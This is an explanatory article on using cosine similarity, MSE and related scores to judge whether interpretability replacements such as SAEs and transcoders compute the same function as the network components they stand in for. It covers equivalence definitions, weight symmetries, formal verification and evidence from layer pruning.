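# Cosine similarity and mean squared error as tests of whether two neural network components compute the same function

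## What is compared, and what the two scores measure

Cosine similarity and mean squared error (MSE) measure how close two lists of numbers are. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use them to compare part of a network with a simpler substitute they have built for it. A cosine similarity near 1 or an MSE near 0 counts as evidence that the two compute the same function. The strength of that evidence depends on what the scores measure and which inputs were used to compute them, and either score can be misleading.

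### Components and replacements

A neural network is a calculation whose intermediate results are vectors (ordered lists of numbers). A component is any part of the network that maps an input vector to an output vector, such as a whole layer or a small piece of one.

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which a stack of layers then updates. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, that vector has 768 coordinates. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

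x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

An attention head carries information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both add their output to x, and the running total is called the residual stream.

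Each hidden neuron in an MLP tends to respond to many unrelated things, so inspecting neurons one by one reveals little. Researchers therefore build a replacement for the MLP with parts that are easier to label. To test the replacement g against the original component f, they feed both the same input x and compare the outputs y = f(x) and ŷ = g(x), repeating this for many inputs.

### SAEs, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

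A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a vector from a few active features. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it has two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction that feature adds to the output. The training loss is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of z that keeps most activations at zero. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE has 16 million features and reconstructs vectors from the residual stream of GPT-4.

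When researchers insert an SAE into a network, it replaces a step that passes x along unchanged. The original function f is therefore the identity function, and the scores measure how well the SAE reconstructs x from its sparse code.

A transcoder has nearly the same architecture as an SAE but a different target. It takes an MLP's input and is trained to minimize the squared error between its output and the MLP's output, again with a sparsity penalty. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Sparse Transformer*, a 2026 paper on a testbed for interpretability methods, notes that this problem is harder than the SAE's because a transcoder must approximate the MLP's nonlinear map without receiving the MLP's output as input, while an SAE receives its target as input and only needs a sparse code for it. It therefore makes full sense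 to ask whether a transcoder and its MLP compute the same function.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extend the transcoder to multiple layers. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training loss is the sum of the squared errors of all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Replacing every MLP with the CLT gives what they call a replacement model. They built such models for an 18-layer research transformer and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using up to 30 million features for Haiku.

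A reported MSE measures squared error, which the replacement is trained to reduce in all three cases. Papers usually report cosine similarity alongside it. For SAEs, both are standard outputs of the *SAEBench* (2025) test suite, which Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls the de facto standard. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists MSE, explained variance and cosine similarity as that suite's measures of reconstruction. For transcoders, *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a normalised MSE for each transcoder in an image-generating model, and a cosine similarity and an MSE for the model with all 32 of its MLPs replaced. For their largest CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Haiku.

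### The four scores on a small batch

Take a component with two-dimensional outputs and a batch of two inputs, A and B.

| Input | Original output y | Replacement output ŷ | Error ŷ − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (1, −1) |
| B | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | (−1, 0) |

**Cosine similarity** is the cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors:

cos θ = (y · ŷ) / (‖y‖ ‖ŷ‖)

The dot product y · ŷ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The length ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. For A, the dot product is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For B, the cosine is 20/(5·4) = 1, since the two vectors point the same way and differ only in length. The average cosine over the batch is 0.98.

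**Mean squared error** is the average of the squared differences over all coordinates and inputs:

MSE = mean of (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

The squared differences are 1 and 1 for A and 1 and 0 for B, so their average is 3/4 = 0.75. Many papers, including those of Gao and Ameisen, instead sum the squared differences over the coordinates, written ‖ŷ − y‖². This gives 2 for A and 1 for B, or 1.5 on average. The two conventions differ by a factor equal to the number of coordinates, which is 2 here and 768 for a vector in GPT-2 small.

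MSE also depends on the scale of the vectors being compared. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) lists scores for ready-made SAEs at each layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model. The MSE is 0.14 at layer 0 and more than eight times as large, 1.20, at layer 10, while the share of variance that the SAE fails to capture rises only from about 5% to 13%. Much of the difference in MSE comes from the larger activations at the later layer. An MSE of 0.14 therefore can't be judged good or bad without knowing how large the outputs were.

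**Normalised MSE** removes the scale by dividing by the squared size of the original output:

normalised MSE = (mean of ‖ŷ − y‖²) / (mean of ‖y‖²)

Both original outputs have squared length 25, so the batch scores 1.5/25 = 0.06, with no mean subtracted. A perfect replacement scores 0, and one that always outputs the zero vector scores 1.

**Variance explained** measures the error against how much the original output moves around its own average ȳ:

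variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖ŷ − y‖²) / (mean of ‖y − ȳ‖²)

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses this formula under the name R². In the batch, ȳ is (4, 2). The original outputs differ from ȳ by (−1, 2) and (1, −2), each with squared length 5, so the variance explained is 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.70. A replacement that ignores its input and always outputs ȳ, the best constant, scores zero. The transcoders in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) begin training as constant functions with a variance explained of zero.

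| Score | Value for the batch |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, averaged | 0.98 |
| MSE, per coordinate | 0.75 |
| Normalised MSE, mean not subtracted | 0.06 |
| Normalised MSE, mean subtracted | 0.30 |
| Variance explained | 0.70 |

The two normalised values differ by a factor of five because these outputs have a large average, (4, 2), which counts towards ‖y‖² but not towards the variance. Published papers use both conventions, and it is hard to tell from the name which one is meant. Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always predicting the mean activation. *Mind the Tail* (2026) does the same and treats "normalized MSE" and "fraction of variance unexplained" as one quantity. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) divides by the mean square without subtracting the mean, and reports the result beside a cosine. Before computing the error, Gao and colleagues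 also subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates and scale the result to length 1. This is different from subtracting the average over inputs.

Two smaller choices also change the scores. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, the formula for explained variance uses the variance of the error in the numerator, where the formula above uses its mean square. A constant offset in the replacement's output then doesn't lower the score, and the batch would score 0.75 instead of 0.70. When the original outputs differ in length, the result also depends on whether the division comes before or after the averaging. If two inputs each have a squared error of 1, and their original outputs have squared lengths of 1 and 100, averaging the two ratios gives 0.505, while dividing the average squared error by the average squared length gives about 0.02.

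### The identity that ties the scores together

For a single pair of vectors, cosine similarity and squared error are two views of the same triangle. Expanding the square gives

‖ŷ − y‖² = ‖ŷ‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 y · ŷ

and y · ŷ equals ‖y‖ ‖ŷ‖ cos θ by the definition of the cosine. Write r for the length ratio ‖ŷ‖/‖y‖ and divide everything by ‖y‖²:

‖ŷ − y‖² / ‖y‖² = 1 + r² − 2r·cos θ

This is the law of cosines with one side scaled to length 1. The left-hand side is the normalised MSE of that one pair, without mean subtraction. For input A, r is 1 and the cosine is 0.96, so the formula gives 1 + 1 − 1.92 = 0.08. For input B, r is 0.8 and the cosine is 1, so it gives 1 + 0.64 − 1.6 = 0.04. The average of the two is 0.06, as found above.

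When the lengths are equal, r = 1 and the right-hand side simplifies to 2 − 2·cos θ. A cosine of 0.99 then gives a normalised MSE of 0.02. Normalised MSE is a squared quantity, so the error vector is √0.02 ≈ 0.14 times as long as the original output. A replacement that doubles every output has a cosine of exactly 1, but r = 2, so its normalised MSE is 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, the same as for a replacement that always outputs zero.

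| Cosine | Angle | Normalised MSE at equal length | Error length relative to the original | Lowest normalised MSE at any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.002 | 4.5% | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.02 | 14% | 0.020 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.10 | 32% | 0.098 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.20 | 45% | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.40 | 63% | 0.36 |

The last column comes from rearranging the identity:

1 + r² − 2r·cos θ = sin²θ + (r − cos θ)²

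The term sin²θ is the error due to direction, and changing the length of the replacement's output doesn't affect it. The other term is the error due to length. For angles below 90°, it is zero when r = cos θ, where the replacement's output is slightly shorter than the original's. Training on squared error pushes a replacement towards that length. If the replacement reaches it, the normalised error depends only on the cosine, so the two scores carry the same information.

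This probably partly explains a finding by Zhang and Wang (2026) in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They ranked 610 SAEs by MSE, by explained variance and by cosine similarity. The Spearman correlation, which is −1 when one ranking exactly reverses the other, was between −0.97 and −0.99 for MSE against cosine similarity, and between −0.99 and −1.00 for MSE against explained variance. They conclude that MSE alone is enough for ranking SAEs. This is reasonable for SAEs trained in similar ways, but it does not carry over to replacements whose lengths are unconstrained.

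When a vector turns but keeps its length, the identity gives a normalised error of 2 − 2·cos θ, which rises to 2 at a right angle and 4 for a full reversal. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* is therefore wrong to recommend cosine similarity on the ground that such changes look harmless under MSE. They can look harmless only under unnormalised MSE, and only when the vectors are short.

The length ratio r can be hard to recover from published scores. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the original model and a version of their replacement model, and compared the resulting changes one layer later. They found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised MSE of about 0.4. If they normalised by the squared length of the original's change, these numbers exactly fit changes of equal length, as the last row of the table shows. They also fit a replacement whose change is only 60% as long,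 since 1 + 0.36 − 0.96 is also 0.40. The published scores are rounded averages, so the identity holds only roughly for them. Reporting r beside the two scores would show how the lengths compare.

All of these formulas use output vectors from a test batch, which contains only some of the inputs a component could receive. The question is what we can conclude about two functions from scores computed on some of their outputs.

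## What it means for two components to be functionally equivalent

"Two components compute the same function" can mean anything from equal outputs on one input to equal outputs on every input, reached by the same steps. Each of these claims needs an exact definition because test scores support only some of them.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

As before, f is the original and g is the replacement. D is the test distribution, meaning the probability distribution of the test inputs. In the table, f is a single neuron, f(x) = ReLU(x), and D is uniform from −10 to 10. Each row except the last gives a g for which that row's claim is true but the next row's is false.

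| Claim | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Equal on one input | f(a) = g(a) for one input a | g(x) = 2 matches f at 2, but at 3 it gives 2 instead of 3. |
| 2. Equal on a finite test set | f(x) = g(x) for every x in a list x₁, …, xₙ | g(x) = x matches f at 1, 2 and 3, but its MSE over D is 16.7. |
| 3. Close on average | The mean of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² over D is at most τ | g(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.1 has an MSE of 0.01, but every output is off by 0.1, so it fails claim 4 with ε = 0.05. |
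| 4. (ε, δ)-equivalent | ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ when x comes from D | g(x) = min(ReLU(x), 10) matches f on all of D, so ε and δ are both 0, but at 1,000 it gives 10 instead of 1,000. |
| 5. Equal on every input | f(x) = g(x) for every x in the input space, here all real numbers | g(x) = (x + abs(x))/2 always matches f, but it goes through an absolute value, which f never computes. |
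| 6. Equal on every input, by the same steps | Claim 5 holds, and the intermediate values of g match those of f on every input, apart from their order and a positive rescaling | g(x) = ReLU(2x)/2 |

The 16.7 in the second row comes from the negative half of D, where g returns x instead of 0. The average of x² over that half is 33.3, and the other half contributes nothing, which halves the average over all of D.

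Claims 5 and 6 imply all the claims above them in the table, but the other claims do not always imply those above them. A replacement that is off by 1,000 on one input in a million and exact on the others is (0, 10⁻⁶)-equivalent to the original, yet its MSE is 1. A small MSE does limit how often large errors occur. With an MSE of 0.01, at most 1% of inputs can have an error of 1 or more.

A measured MSE estimates the average in claim 3. Cosine similarity doesn't establish any of the six claims on its own, since a replacement that doubles every output still scores 1. A version of claim 5 called ε-equivalence lets the outputs differ by up to a small amount ε, with no exceptions. Claim 6 depends on which intermediate values count as steps. For an MLP, the natural choice is the outputs of the hidden neurons.

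### Definitions from model extraction

Several of these definitions come from research on model extraction, in which an attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs tries to build a copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate three goals that such an attacker could have:

- Task accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct answer on inputs from the task.
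- Fidelity is the probability that the copy agrees with the original on inputs from a chosen distribution. The authors count two classifiers as agreeing when they pick the same label.
- Functional equivalence means that the copy and the original give the same output on every possible input.

Suppose the original classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. A copy that gets all 100 right has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 90%, because it doesn't reproduce the ten mistakes. Someone who wants to understand the original needs a copy that repeats every answer, including the mistakes, which gives it a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%.

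A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on every distribution, but perfect fidelity on one distribution doesn't guarantee functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues explain that natural data tend to fill only a small part of the input space, which makes fidelity on them much easier to achieve than equivalence.

The (ε, δ) definition comes from Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They developed an attack that recovers a ReLU network's weights from its outputs, and they measured its success in two ways. They ran the copy and the original on a billion inputs and reported the largest difference between their outputs as ε for δ = 10⁻⁹. They also calculated an upper bound on the difference over all inputs, which gives ε for δ = 0.

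For a network with 100,480 parameters, the largest sampled difference was about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ and the bound was 3.7 × 10⁻⁸. For a network with only 1,110 parameters but three hidden layers, the largest sampled difference was 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the bound was 9.0 × 10⁻⁸, about 300 times larger. The true worst case lies between the sampled difference and the bound, and even a billion samples aren't enough to determine its exact value.

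*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) keeps this definition and aims for δ = 0, so ε bounds the maximum error. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) loosens the definition for an attacker who sees only the predicted label, and accepts a copy that matches the original up to a fixed positive factor. Cosine similarity is looser still because it ignores any positive factor, even one that varies between inputs.

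### Different weights, same function

If two components have the same architecture, it is tempting to skip the test inputs and compare the weights. This can miss an exact match. Take an original with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

Now swap the two neurons. Double the input weights of the one that comes first and halve its output weight, and do the opposite to the other:

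g(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(4x₁ − 2x₂) + 6·ReLU(0.5x₁ + x₂)

f and g agree on every input, because the order of a sum doesn't matter and ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. For example, at (1, 1), f gives 9 + 4 = 13 and g gives 4 + 9 = 13, and at (−1, 1), both give 3. But their input weights, written as (1, 2, 2, −1) and (4, −2, 0.5, 1), have a dot product of 4 − 4 + 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0, the same as for two unrelated directions.

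These changes are called weight symmetries. Reordering neurons preserves the component's function with any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. Rescaling does so with ReLU but not with smooth activation functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses. A third symmetry in Jagielski's paper adds a dead neuron, which never affects the output.

To compare the two networks, Carlini and colleagues match each neuron in the copy to one in the original, find the scale factor for each pair, and then subtract the weights. For some networks the matching failed even though the outputs agreed to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on the billion samples, so the researchers suspected that other symmetries exist.

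In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) explain that for almost all networks with one hidden layer, reordering and rescaling neurons are the only symmetries, meaning parameter changes that preserve the network's function. Deeper networks have more. One uses the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), which lets a neuron change sign if another part of the network supplies the missing z. Past the first layer, inputs are never negative, so a neuron with no negative weights or bias is always on and can supply it. Another symmetry arises when a first-layer neuron switches on or off only where every second-layer neuron outputs zero, so its switching point can move without affecting the network's output.

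Aligning weights does not help compare a transcoder with an MLP, because the transcoder usually has far more hidden features than the MLP has neurons, so they cannot be matched one-to-one. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) gives a weight-based score that ignores symmetries, but it applies only to networks built from polynomials.

### What formal verification can prove

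A test set can't establish that two networks are equal on every input unless it contains every input, and the networks may differ on only a tiny fraction of them. Jagielski and colleagues construct a network that reads k input values, each with p possible settings, and outputs zero on all but at most one in pᵏ inputs. Its first layer needs 3k neurons, so with ten 8-bit pixels, 30 neurons are enough to limit non-zero outputs to at most one in 256¹⁰ inputs, or about one in 10²⁴.

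Formal verification tries to prove equivalence from the weights instead. This is hard in general, and Jagielski's proof of the difficulty is short enough to work through by hand. Take the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and ask whether some of them add up to 19. Let each of four inputs be 0 or 1, to mark which numbers to include, and let s be the sum of the included numbers. The original f always outputs 0, and the replacement is

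g = ReLU(s − 18.5) + ReLU(s − 19.5) − 2·ReLU(s − 19)

This equals 0.5 when s is 19 and 0 at every other whole number. The two networks therefore agree on 15 of the 16 inputs and differ on the one that picks 5 and 14. Deciding whether they are equivalent means solving the puzzle, which is called subset sum. It is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. With 40 numbers there are about 10¹² inputs, and if only one of them solves the puzzle, the MSE on a random test set will almost certainly be exactly zero.

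How hard it is to decide whether two networks are equal depends on their depth and on the set of inputs. The puzzle allows only zeros and ones as inputs. For inputs that can be any real numbers, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether two ReLU networks with one hidden layer are equal. They also prove that the problem is coNP-complete for any fixed depth of two or more hidden layers, which means that a counterexample is easy to check but proving that none exists can take exponentially long. Gegenfurtner and colleagues find a fast algorithm for one family of networks with two hidden layers, as long as the weights avoid certain special values.

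A trained approximation almost never equals its target exactly, so the useful question is whether the two components' outputs stay within ε of each other over some region of inputs. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that deciding this is coNP-complete for ReLU networks in general. Checking exact equality is tractable for a ReLU MLP and a ReLU transcoder, because each has only one hidden layer.

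Practical tools calculate limits on the outputs of both networks over a whole region of inputs. If they treat the two networks separately, the limits are often too wide to be useful. Suppose f(x) = x and g(x) = 1.01x, with x between −1 and 1. The outputs of f range from −1 to 1 and those of g from −1.01 to 1.01, so the ranges alone allow a difference of 2.01. Differential verification instead tracks the difference itself, which is 0.01x and never exceeds 0.01. If the limits are still too wide, the tool splits the region in half and repeats the calculation on each half.

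In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues built a tool of this kind and tested it on networks before and after pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller. On networks that read handwritten digits, it proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases, compared with 175 for the best general-purpose verifier. Most guarantees in this field cover only small regions around chosen data points. For classifiers, Teuber, Kern and colleagues consider it typically impossible to prove that both networks pick the same label over large parts of the input space, because pruning always changes some answers. They propose requiring the same label only where the original network is confident.

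Two networks can be ε-equivalent and still choose different labels. If the original scores two classes at 1.00 and 0.99 and the replacement scores them at 0.99 and 1.00, each score differs by only 0.01, but the chosen label changes.

These methods work only on small networks. A 2020 method handled a pair of digit classifiers with 84 ReLU neurons in total. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests tools that check the program code of a single network, and reports an upper limit of 64 to 512 neurons. A single MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons. For larger networks, the calculated bounds tend to become too loose to prove anything useful. *SimCert* (2026) addresses this with a probabilistic guarantee, which amounts to establishing claim 4 instead of claim 5.

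Besides size, differences in architecture and weights can make two components harder to compare. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses differential verification to compare a network with a version whose activation functions are polynomials, and notes that the method gives tighter bounds when the two networks have the same architecture and similar weights. A transcoder and its MLP meet neither condition. For whole transformers, no general equivalence test can exist in the idealized form that theorists use. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove that no algorithm can determine for every such transformer whether it accepts any input. A general equivalence test could determine this by comparing the transformer with one that accepts nothing. With fixed-precision arithmetic, the question of whether a transformer accepts any input becomes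 answerable, but it can still require an extremely large amount of computation.

Researchers can check one kind of equivalence on large models, which is whether two software implementations of the same model with the same weights compute the same thing. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that matches the intermediate steps of the two programs one by one, working towards the output. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new ones that developers confirmed. Even so, some of the matching rules rest on random tests instead of proofs. The method works because the two programs share most of their steps, but a researcher comparing an MLP with a transcoder doesn't know in advance whether those two do.

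### The argument from scores to equivalence

Without a proof, researchers rely on scores. The argument that "the scores are near perfect on the test set, so the components are equivalent" needs seven premises. The first is the measurement itself, and the brackets name the section that examines each of the others.

1. On the test set, the average cosine similarity is near 1 and the MSE is near 0.
2. A cosine similarity near 1 means that the outputs agree in every way that matters (*Cosine similarity and what it leaves out*).
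3. A low average error means a low error on each test input (*Mean squared error and what an average hides*).
4. A small error in the component's output causes only a small change in the output of the whole model (*Putting the replacement into the model and measuring its output*).
5. What holds on the test inputs also holds across the distribution they came from (*How many test inputs are enough*).
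6. That distribution covers every kind of input the claim is about (*Which inputs to test on*).
7. Components that give the same outputs on all those inputs reach them by the same steps (*Equal outputs from different computations*).

Therefore, the replacement is equivalent to the original.

A researcher needs only the measured MSE and enough test inputs to claim that a replacement is close on average over D. But a researcher who reads a transcoder's features as an explanation of how the MLP works is making claim 6, which requires all the listed premises.

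## Cosine similarity and what it leaves out

Premise 2 of that argument, that a cosine similarity near 1 means the outputs agree in every way that matters, is false. Cosine similarity is calculated from the two output vectors alone, but what matters depends on how the rest of the model uses the output. A replacement can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original and get everything important wrong, or a similarity of 0 and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

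### Length

Doubling every output, which leaves the cosine at 1, would be harmless if the next step in the model ignored length as well, and in a transformer it partly does. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation layer rescales the vector to a standard size. Suppose the stream is (4, 0), the component adds (0, 3), and the normalisation layer simply divides by the length. (Real ones also multiply by learned constants, and some first subtract the average of the coordinates.)

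| Change | Stream | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | (0.80, 0.60) |
| Whole stream doubled | (8, 6) | (0.80, 0.60) |
| Component's output doubled | (4, 6) | (0.55, 0.83) |
| Component's output halved | (4, 1.5) | (0.94, 0.35) |

Doubling the whole stream doesn't change the next layer's input, but doubling only the component's output rotates that input by 19°, because the component then makes up a larger share of the sum. The cosine between the component's original and doubled outputs is still 1.

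Even when the whole stream doubles, normalisation removes the doubling only from the next layer's input. That layer therefore adds the same vector as before, say (−2, 2), to a stream that is twice as long. The original stream goes from (4, 3) to (2, 5) and the doubled one from (8, 6) to (6, 8), so the two end up pointing 15° apart. The doubling cancels completely only at the final normalisation layer, because no later layer adds to the stream.

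### Large coordinates

Each coordinate contributes to the cosine in proportion to the product of its values in the two vectors, so one very large coordinate can determine the result. For example, an output with one coordinate of 100 and 99 coordinates that are each 1 or −1 has a squared length of 10,000 + 99 = 10,099. A replacement that keeps the large coordinate and flips the sign of all the others has the same length, and its dot product with the original is 10,000 − 99 = 9,901. The cosine is therefore 9,901/10,099, or about 0.98, even though the cosine over the 99 smaller coordinates alone is −1.

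A replacement that ignores its input and always outputs (100, 0, …, 0) does better still, with a cosine of 0.995.

Language models do produce vectors like this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) documents exceptionally large values in the hidden states of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi-2, MPT and Falcon models. Within each model, these values occur in the same few coordinates. Both Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B have them in coordinate 2070, which suggests that one model was trained starting from the other. *House of Cards* (2024) adds that the large values occur at the first token of a text or at delimiter tokens, depending on the model. They appear after several early layers and shrink near the last one.

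The large values can come from a single MLP. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one coordinate of that MLP's input. When the coordinate is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the MLP's output is approximately a mixture of a few columns of its second weight matrix, and those columns contain the large values. A transcoder that reproduced the MLP's response to that one coordinate would have a cosine near 1 on the affected tokens, whatever it did with the other coordinates.

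In the layers that follow, the direction of the affected token's vector barely depends on the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) compares these vectors across different inputs to Qwen3-4B and finds that their cosine similarity stays nearly unchanged from the layer where the large values emerge. A constant vector would therefore score well on cosine similarity at such a token.

Only a few tokens in a text have these values, so they raise a cosine averaged over thousands of tokens only slightly. They matter more for short prompts, or when a researcher looks at a delimiter token in particular. Anisotropy is a more widespread problem. Most of a model's vectors lean in the same few directions, which raises the cosine for every token. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a check for whether a text encoder's geometry makes cosine unreliable.

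Computing the cosine for a replacement that always outputs the average shows how much of a score comes from a shared direction. In the batch of two inputs used earlier, the original outputs were (3, 4) and (5, 0), and their average was (4, 2). That constant has a cosine of 0.89 with both outputs, although it explains none of the variance. The replacement in that example scored 0.98, only 0.09 higher than the constant. Subtracting the average (4, 2) from all the vectors before computing the cosines lowers the replacement's score from 0.98 to 0.89. In the example with 100 coordinates, if the large one is always 100 and the others each average zero across inputs, subtracting the average lowers the score from 0.98 to −1.

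The ordinary cosine is still needed alongside the cosine with the average subtracted, because the large values affect the model. *House of Cards* reports that attention is heavily skewed towards the tokens that carry them. A replacement that got the small coordinates right and the large one wrong could disturb attention throughout the text. Reporting both cosines covers errors in the large and small coordinates.

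### The skip connection

A skip connection carries the residual stream around a transformer block unchanged, and the block then adds its output to the stream. A researcher can compute the cosine on the block's own output or on the stream after the addition, and the results can be very different.

Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and the block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. A replacement that adds the opposite vector has a cosine of −1 with the block's output. When each output is added to the stream, the two sums both have squared length 101 and their dot product is 100 − 1 = 99, so their cosine is 99/101 ≈ 0.98.

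If the block's output is k times as long as the stream it is added to and at right angles to it, reversing that output gives a cosine of (1 − k²)/(1 + k²) between the original and altered sums. Removing the block gives 1/√(1 + k²).

| Length of block output relative to stream (k) | Cosine on the stream, output reversed | Cosine on the stream, block removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
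| 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.835 | 0.958 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.707 |

For a block with k = 0.1, a cosine of 0.98 on the stream is worse than the cosine for removing the block entirely. Any cosine measured on the stream should therefore be reported with the cosine for removing the block.

The cosine similarity of the residual stream would still be the right measure if small changes to the stream always had small effects. Research on removing layers tests whether they do.

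### What happens when a layer is removed

Engineers can prune a language model by removing whole layers, and many use cosine similarity to choose which ones. They score each layer by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and its output, averaged over tokens, and remove the layers with the lowest scores. A low score means the layer barely changes the direction of the residual stream.

Removing a layer is equivalent to replacing it with the identity function, so the cosine between the layer's input and output is also the cosine between the replacement's output and the original's. Pruning experiments therefore show how much a replacement with a high cosine can damage the network.

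Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that the damage can be total. For any ε above zero and any set of distinct labelled texts, they show that there is a transformer with these properties:

- It labels every text correctly.
- One of its middle layers has a score of exactly ε, and all other layers have higher scores.
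- Without that layer, it labels every text incorrectly.

A simplified version of their proof uses three coordinates and three blocks. The model chooses class 0 if the first coordinate is larger than the second, and class 1 otherwise. The third coordinate has no effect on the choice. Suppose the correct answer is class 0.

| Stage | What the block does | Stream afterwards | Cosine with the stream before |
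|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Block 1 | Adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.01 |
| Block 2 | Adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.99995 |
| Block 3 | Adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself, and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.01 |

The full model compares 101 with 1 and correctly chooses class 0. Without block 2, the first coordinate is still 0 when it reaches block 3, and 100 times 0 is 0. The stream ends at (0, 1, 0) and the model wrongly chooses class 1, even though block 2 has by far the lowest score of the three, 0.00005.

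The construction requires a later layer that amplifies a small change, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. It also requires a coordinate that is large but irrelevant to the answer, so that the other blocks appear important. The theorem proves only that such transformers exist, so how often trained models behave this way has to be measured.

Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from three language models, Mistral, Pythia and OLMo. They used ten datasets, including general web text (C4), code (CodeAlpaca), mathematics (MathInstruct) and multiple-choice questions (such as ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag). For each layer, they compared the cosine-based score with the change in accuracy after removal. They excluded the first two and last two of each model's 32 layers as obviously important outliers, leaving 28.

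If the score worked perfectly, layers with higher scores would cause larger losses of accuracy, and the correlation between the score and the change in accuracy would be close to −1. The correlations were −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. Squaring them shows that a straight-line fit to the score accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in that change.

The clearest failure is layer 16 of OLMo. It has a low score, so its input and output point in nearly the same direction, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets. Without this layer, the model did no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge.

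The cosine-based scores are also similar across datasets, but the effect of removing a layer varies widely. Removing block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct and by about 1% on CodeAlpaca. Removing block 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on MathInstruct and lowered it by about 6% on CodeAlpaca. A replacement can therefore have nearly the same cosine on two tasks but cause severe harm on only one of them.

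Two other factors may partly explain the weak correlation, though neither explains a case like layer 16. Leaving out the four outlying layers probably lowered the correlation, since a score's success in identifying those layers no longer counts toward it. Also, on four of the datasets, the cosine is averaged over all tokens in long passages, while the accuracy depends on the last token of each example.

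#### Is 93.8% a high error rate?

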